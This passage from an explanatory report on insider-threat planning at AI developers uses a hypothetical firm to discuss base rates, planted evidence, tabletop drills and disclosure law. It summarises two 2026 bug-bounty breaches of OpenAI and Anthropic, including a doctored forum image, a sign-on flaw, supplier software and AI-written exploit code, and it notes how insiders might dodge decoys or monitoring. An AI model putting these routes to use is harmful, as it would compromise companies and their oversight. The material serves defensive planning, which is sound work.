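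Mandel and colleagues found no significant difference in how participants ranked the explanations either. This matters because defenders could object that ACH is meant to rank explanations, not to produce exact probabilities. They could also object that the tribe problem was too tidy, since real analysts face missing and misleading reports. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that doesn't help with a clean problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. I find this only partly convincing, because ACH was designed for people who have had weeks to grow attached to a theory, and participants in the tribe problem got everything in one sitting.

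The best argument for ACH may be that it lets others review an analyst's thinking, rather than that it improves accuracy. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (Sheen, 2021) reproduces a passage in which Heuer and Randolph Pherson say this of structured methods. Analysts told them that one of the most valuable benefits was hearing differences of opinion early. A written matrix would let Larkfield's board see in a year's time why the team suspected an engineer. But nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, so the record can also be misleading.

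Simple arithmetic improved accuracy much more. Mandel and colleagues took each analyst's four probabilities and adjusted them as little as possible so that they added up to 100 per cent. That cut the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and averaging just two or three analysts achieved most of that extra gain. Some of the gain from averaging is a mathematical effect, because averaging random numbers reduced their error about as much. But averaging also steadily improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, which it couldn't do for random numbers.

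Larkfield can do the same in ten minutes. Three people separately write down their probabilities for a bug, a mistake and sabotage. If one of them writes 60%, 40% and 30%, the total is 130%, so she subtracts 10 points from each to get 50%, 30% and 20%. The team then averages the three sets. A matrix is still useful as a list of what to check, as long as someone adds a row at the top showing how often each cause has occurred before.

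### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The prior odds of guilt are much lower when investigators screen a list of employees than when they start from an event, as in the cases so far.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through an example for the US Department of Energy, which was giving polygraph tests to staff at its laboratories. In the example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and the polygraph is more accurate than the research gave reason to expect.

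| Setting of the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 |

A person who fails the polygraph at the sensitive setting has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy. The test flags 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of innocent people, so by Bayes' rule a failure multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 5, from 1:999 to 5:999. At the strict setting, a person who fails has about a 5 per cent chance of being a spy, but most spies pass. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), the statement that presented the findings, called the test a "blunt instrument" and noted that the example assumes no spy has learned how to beat it.

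Software that monitors staff for odd behaviour can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If it wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each working day, Larkfield's 3,000 staff will set off 750 false alarms over 250 working days. A single real insider might add one or two. Whoever reads the alerts will soon stop reading them carefully. Limiting the software to the 60 people who can change a release reduces the false alarms to 15 a year, few enough for one person to investigate properly.

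The council advised that a failed polygraph should lead only to a detailed follow-up, never directly to action against the employee. It also noted that doctors can screen for rare diseases with poor tests because they have a better second test, which the polygraph lacks. Larkfield does have a second check, since it can look at what the engineer copied and ask his manager neutrally whether he is helping the other team. An alert is useful if it leads to this kind of check, but putting it in a personnel file or counting it against a promotion does harm on very weak evidence.

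False alarms will also affect some groups more than others. The council cited evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups can show the same bodily responses as liars. Similarly, monitoring software could wrongly flag an engineer who logs in from another country and sends messages at night because his parents live abroad. Larkfield should track who gets flagged, and change or drop any signal that mostly picks out people for their family ties.

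The council acknowledged that screening might deter some spies and prompt confessions, as long as people believe it works. But it warned that an agency that trusts its test too much may relax its other precautions. Ding's uploads went on for months even though the company monitored file transfers.

### When somebody planted the sign

These calculations assume that nobody is manipulating the evidence. A hostile intelligence service may well do so, and the engineer's account is an obvious tool for it.

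Suppose half of all saboteurs use their own account and half use a stolen login. A saboteur using his own account might go on leave first, to have an alibi, in 10 per cent of cases. A thief prefers an account nobody is watching, and picks an absent person's 70 per cent of the time. The average is the 40 per cent in the table, so the chance of sabotage is still 17 per cent. But if it was sabotage, the odds are 7 to 1 that someone stole the engineer's login. So although the engineer's name is the only one in the log, the chance that he is guilty is about 2 per cent.

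Attackers can also use decoys. A noisy attack on Larkfield's login page could keep the whole security team busy while doctored examples arrive from the supplier. Larkfield can guard against this by keeping one or two people on their normal watch during any incident.

Defenders can set decoys, such as a file called "release keys" that no honest employee has a reason to open. If 30 per cent of thieves would open it in a year and only one honest person in 1,000 would, the likelihood ratio is 300. If one employee in 1,000 is a thief, someone who opens the file has about a 23 per cent chance of being one. That is far better than a polygraph, but the person is still more likely to have been curious or clicked by mistake. A thief who knows about the decoy can avoid it, or open it from a colleague's computer.

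An attacker's most damaging trick may be to provoke a purge. A month before delivery, an anonymous email might name four release engineers and attach bank records of payments from abroad, which would take an afternoon to forge. If Larkfield suspends all four, it may have nobody left who can approve a repair, and the attacker won't have had to touch the model. In the 1960s the CIA's head of counter-intelligence, James Angleton, believed a defector who told him that Moscow had an agent inside the agency. The search found no such agent but damaged the careers of several loyal officers. Nobody has shown that Moscow planned it, but the damage would have suited an adversary.

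Larkfield should therefore ask who could have produced each piece of evidence, and act against a person only on evidence that the suspected adversary could not easily have produced. The copy of the integrity logs held by someone outside the training team would qualify, but an attachment to an anonymous email wouldn't. The team should also limit its suspicion. If it treats incriminating evidence as proof of guilt, and evidence of innocence as proof that the suspect is good at deceiving them, nothing it finds can change its mind.

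### The first few days

When a training run fails, the engineers will want to restart it from the last good checkpoint. But restarting a server erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of what happened. Before the restart, somebody outside the training team should copy the logs, settings, recent checkpoints and contents of memory to storage that the team can't reach, and record who made each copy and when. The computers may stand idle for a few hours. The run can then restart with the old settings.

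Next, Larkfield should limit access without alerting anyone. It could announce a routine password change for everybody in post-training and require a second approval for all changes to settings. This shuts out a thief with a stolen login, and if the engineer is innocent, he never has to learn that he was a suspect. The few people who know should talk in person or by phone, because a thief with an employee's login may be reading the company's messages.

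Watching quietly can produce better evidence than a confrontation, as it did with the recorder at OpenAI, but it is acceptable only while the possible harm is contained. If weights are leaving the company's network, or a customer is already using the damaged model, Larkfield should cut off access at once, even though this warns the attacker. It should also set a time limit on the watching, perhaps five days, because investigators can always find a reason to wait for more proof.

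Outside investigators should come in as soon as the first check fails to find an innocent cause, because Larkfield's own staff may be friends of the engineer or may have caused the fault themselves. But outsiders can favour whoever pays them. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the witness's credibility than those working for the prosecution. The auditor who reports to the board should therefore hire the investigators and give them the logs without saying which explanation the company prefers. Larkfield should involve an employment lawyer before anyone interviews the engineer.

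It is harder to decide when to tell the authorities. A counter-intelligence service may already know about the thief and can follow a trail abroad that Larkfield can't. But once Larkfield reports, it loses some control. The police might seize servers it needs for the delivery, news of the case might leak, and the home government is also the customer. At 17 per cent, with the model still in training, Larkfield can reasonably finish its own check first. It should report at once if somebody is in danger, if the law or the contract sets a deadline, or if evidence that the attacker could not have planted points to a foreign state. The people named in the decision rules decide when to report, and they should arrange a contact at the agency in advance.

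If the cause turns out to be a scheduled job, the team should remove the engineer's name from the file and keep the rest. The odds of 1 to 99 came from records of earlier incidents, and adding this bug to the records will make those odds slightly more reliable the next time a run goes wrong.

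## Testing the plan and judging whether it works

Larkfield now has a plan, but nobody has used it. The managers who wrote the decision rules may disagree about what the rules mean, and the engineer who has to freeze updates at two in the morning may never have tried it. Cheap tests should come first, so that Larkfield doesn't pay outsiders to find faults a colleague could find by reading the logs.

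### Reading the records

In a document review, somebody who didn't write the plan compares it with the company's records. Larkfield's plan requires an assigned engineer to approve every release before it goes out, so a reviewer can take 50 releases at random and compare their approval and release times. If 5 per cent of releases went out before their approval, she has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. She can also ring the number listed for each deputy and see who answers. Two people could do this in a week, for about $20,000 in pay. The main danger is that tidy records could falsely reassure the company, since they don't show what people do under pressure.

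### A two-hour tabletop

In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers talk through a staged event. The organiser scripts the adversary's actions in advance, unlike in a forecasting game. The exercise shows whether the players know who decides, what they may do and whom to tell.

Larkfield's version combines its scenarios and starts three weeks after delivery. The ten players include the chief executive, the board chair, the heads of security and insider risk, a lawyer and the manager of the overseas office. Two observers hold the pass criteria, which the players haven't seen, and record the time of every decision.

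| Minute | What the players learn | They pass if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, 9 a.m. Code that the model wrote for the ministry lets outsiders into the passport system. An engineer blames a mistake in the latest update. | Somebody starts the four-hour clock and has the logs copied before anyone restarts a server |
| 20 | Monday, 1 p.m. Engineers have corrected the mistake, but the fault remains. | The head of security freezes updates and moves the ministry to the previous model within ten minutes of play |
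| 40 | The overseas manager rings. The data centre's licence will lapse in 21 days unless the police get the model without the surveillance ban. May she offer a small trial? | They tell her to offer nothing |
| 50 | The chief executive boards a flight, and the organiser sends him out of the room. | The chair takes over without a debate and has the lawyers send the prepared refusal |
| 65 | An anonymous email accuses a release engineer of taking foreign money and attaches bank records. | They ask who could have forged the records and don't suspend him on that evidence |
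| 80 | The log shows an unapproved release from that engineer's account, during the freeze. | The head of insider risk undoes it and suspends his access on full pay, and somebody asks who was using the account |
| 95 | A newspaper asks whether criminals have obtained passports. | One person replies, after telling the ministry |
| 105 | Play ends. Everyone writes down, alone, what confused them. | Each fault has an owner and a deadline by minute 120 |

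Larkfield fails if the players miss the freeze or let the manager offer the trial, even if they get everything else right. The email is meant to identify people who think every event calls for action.

The tabletop exercise costs about $25,000 in staff time, most of it for preparation. The script describes the company's weak points, so the organiser should collect every copy. A good performance can also make a board too confident, because in the exercise the head of security only has to say that updates are frozen, while actually freezing them might take all afternoon.

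### A drill at two in the morning

An unannounced drill tests whether the freeze works. Larkfield's organisers could make a test copy of the ministry's service misbehave overnight and time how long the engineer on duty takes to call the head of security, stop updates and switch to the previous model. They might find that her account doesn't have permission to stop updates, a problem that a discussion would probably miss.

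One successful drill doesn't prove much. Even if Larkfield passed ten such drills in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26 per cent. Larkfield should therefore vary the hour, the fault and the person on duty between drills.

Drills disrupt sleep and take up working time, and a badly designed outage drill can cause a real outage. Staff may also dismiss a real attack as another drill. At least two people who know about the drill should watch throughout, there should be an agreed phrase that stops it at once, and a ministry official should know the date. The organisers should never fake a threat to somebody's family. If an engineer can't find the right command, the organisers should fix the instructions rather than mark her down, because otherwise the next engineer will hide her own mistakes.

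### Two break-ins by invitation

An outside attack team looks for routes the company has not thought of. Many developers also run bug bounties, which pay any researcher who reports a security flaw and follows the programme's rules. In 2026, two young security companies used such programmes to break into OpenAI and Anthropic.

Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* describes how three researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI on 25 July. They uploaded a doctored profile picture to OpenAI's community forum, which ran on software from another company, Discourse. An outdated image-processing program on the forum's server mishandled the picture and let them run their own code there. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login open many services, then let them take over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. One account was connected to OpenAI's private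 code, and the researchers submitted a harmless proposed change there as proof.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the code for the first break-in after an older model had failed, and the researchers did the rest by hand. They had a version of Opus 5 with looser restrictions for authorised security work. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports less than $3,000 in model use and a few hours' work. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the researchers reached internal systems in under 72 hours, while Tom's Hardware counts 72 hours from the first finding to the final repair.

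OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of the researchers' report and paid them $6,500. The payment covered only the sign-on flaw, because the forum was outside the bounty programme. A researcher who kept to the programme's limits would not have found the way in. The researchers say they stopped once they had proof and did not study or download the code, so the test didn't show whether an OpenAI reviewer would have approved a harmful change submitted under a colleague's name.

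Cathedral, founded by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, tested Anthropic's security. Its researchers tried for several days to break in directly but failed. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. This gave them access to meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, which summarises a Washington Post report.

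In a milder account, Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for some customers, but said it had not reached source code or model weights. In TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company says its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the report arrived, and that it cut off access the same day. It also informed federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. An attack test should measure how much activity the monitoring misses, which the word "some" leaves unclear.

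Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so it gains from an alarming test result, while Anthropic gains from a reassuring one. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

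Both teams got in through ordinary software at the edge of the company. Larkfield should add branches for its forum and payroll program to its attack tree, which has neither. It should also include suppliers' software in any test, with the suppliers' permission, and agree in writing when the attackers must stop. The attackers should record every command they run, and Larkfield should keep a copy. This would settle most arguments like those Anthropic and Cathedral had.

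Hiring a skilled team to spend months testing a company's security can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also learns how to get into the company, which makes its own laptops worth hacking. OpenAI has accepted this risk. *Partnering with OpenAI* (Zhang) announces that Hacktron will now test OpenAI's connections to outside services, and OpenAI said on 2 November that Cathedral's researchers would join its next round of tests. Two days later, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company had raised its top reward for reporting flaws to nearly $172,000. The higher reward will probably lead more people to look for flaws, though some may look in places the company doesn't want tested.

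### A planted insider

The most realistic test of insider controls uses someone with real access. At Larkfield, a release engineer could volunteer to play a disloyal colleague for a month. He would try to get a harmless, marked file into a release, copy documents he doesn't need and ask a friend to lend him a badge. Only the chair of the board, a lawyer and the head of insider risk would know about the test. They would learn whether monitoring detects someone who already has permission to be there, and whether anyone reports him.

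This test can also do the most damage. A friend who lent the badge out of kindness will feel tricked, and staff who know about the test may dismiss a real thief as another volunteer. They may also stop confiding in colleagues or reporting their own troubles, and Larkfield would then lose one of its best protections. Larkfield should tell everybody that such tests happen, without giving dates, and afterwards report which controls failed without naming the people who failed. If reports to the security team fall in the months after a test, Larkfield should wait longer before running another.

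Some tests are not worth running. For example, offering a fake bribe to an engineer in debt mostly measures how desperate he is, and an employment court might side with him if he challenged the test.

### Warnings that organisations don't act on

A test is useless if managers ignore the result, and staff often know about weaknesses before any tester does. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices said that some employees had been raising concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

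One complaint was that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in a single repository. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Three of the people said OpenAI had not regularly checked its internal tools for security flaws, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after an outsider had taken details about GPT-4.

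OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, that the shared store doesn't contain model weights, and that the 2023 hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. It also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to it in August.

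The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check what they told management or when. But Hacktron did reach the shared code, and OpenAI's statement that it reviews its tools "now" is consistent with the claim that it once didn't. At Anthropic, too, a developer who resigned in September criticised the company's use of Slack for critical work, РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reported.

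In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan examined why organisations overlook such signs. They first advise against assuming that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. They also caution against assuming that people will interpret warning signs correctly or follow security rules, since managers under pressure to meet a deadline are tempted to bend those rules. One of their cases is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues had worried about his extremist views for years, but his superiors gave him favourable evaluations and transferred him to another post.

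The guide covers only disasters, so it can't show how often managers ignored a similar warning and nothing happened. Its explanation still fits Larkfield, where the vice-president who promised four-hour repairs has twice refused to discuss them. Larkfield could record each security warning with its date, the decision and the name of the person who made that decision. A board member could then read the rejected warnings every quarter.

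### What developers must disclose

Outside assessors, such as regulators, auditors and large customers, see much less than staff do, though the law gives them some help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of rules.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. Developers must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. A developer with weak controls can comply by describing them accurately and sticking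 to them, so an assessor can't treat compliance as proof of good security.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI more directly requires companies that sign it to "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage by the models themselves, and to describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. Developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

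Developers also have to report some incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the European code allows two to 15 days, depending on severity. But California counts theft of weights or tampering with them as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt might not have to report it as one.

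### Telling the regulator in confidence

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report to regulators on insider threats in a confidential annex, separate from what the developers publish. They reason that a disloyal employee could use a published description of the monitoring to avoid it.

The annex would cover means, motive and opportunity. For means, the developer would show how much more its internal models could help a malicious insider than public ones. For motive, it would describe its vetting, list breaches of security rules and count the people it had flagged as possible risks, as far as employment and privacy law allow. For opportunity, it would state how many people can use, retrain or copy each model, how many can use versions without safeguards, and what happened when testers posed as insiders backed by an intelligence service. The developer would also have to give the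 best arguments against its own conclusions and explain anything it left out. If something seriously undermined its case that a model was safe to use internally, the developer would have 14 days to send a new case.

One of these indicators, a low number of flagged people, could mislead a regulator. Delaney and colleagues count it as evidence of safety, but a company that never looks will also flag nobody. Suppose one developer flagged two people last year and noticed one of ten staged incidents, while another flagged 20 people and noticed eight of ten. The first developer almost certainly has the worse programme, even though it flagged fewer people. Regulators should therefore ask for the number of people flagged together with the share of staged incidents noticed.

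The proposal covers only harm done through a company's internal models, so it would miss a recorder behind a television. It also assumes that developers can trust the government that reads the annex. Larkfield's home government is also its customer, and might want to know which employees to pressure. The annex should give numbers and job titles but no names, and it should go to a regulator that doesn't answer to the interior ministry. Delaney and colleagues caution that the usefulness of reports depends on how well the regulator can judge them.

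Candour about security gaps is a good sign in a risk report, because an assessor can work with an admitted gap more easily than with a claim to have covered everything. In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic conceded that stopping sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes one such sign from a security campaign in which more than 250 people looked for flaws across over 100 areas of the company's services. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Later checks found that some repairs that engineers had added to the code were not running on the servers. An assessor who had counted closed tickets would therefore have overestimated the company's security.

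| Sign | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Staff close a flaw when they have written the repair | A fresh attack on ten "closed" flaws, on the running systems |
| Reviewers approve everything | Approval times, the number of refusals, and how many deliberately faulty changes reviewers caught |
| Deputies have never made a decision | Timed records of a drill in which the main decider was absent |
| Access only grows | The number of people who can copy weights or change a release, for each of the past four quarters |
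| Attack tests leave out suppliers | The scope of the last test, next to a list of all connected outside software |
| The company passes every test | The last failed test, and what changed in the plan afterwards |
| Nobody reports pressure or strange approaches | The number of reports, and whether those who made them kept their pay and prospects |

None of these signs is conclusive. A small developer may have no reports of pressure because nobody has approached its staff, and reviewers may approve a careful engineer's changes because the changes are sound. The assessor should choose the samples herself, since a company that knows which ten flaws she will check can fix only those ten. She should also talk to people who don't usually meet assessors. If the night-shift engineer can show her how to freeze an update and knows whom to call when the head of security doesn't answer, then the person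 who would have to use at least that part of the plan knows how.
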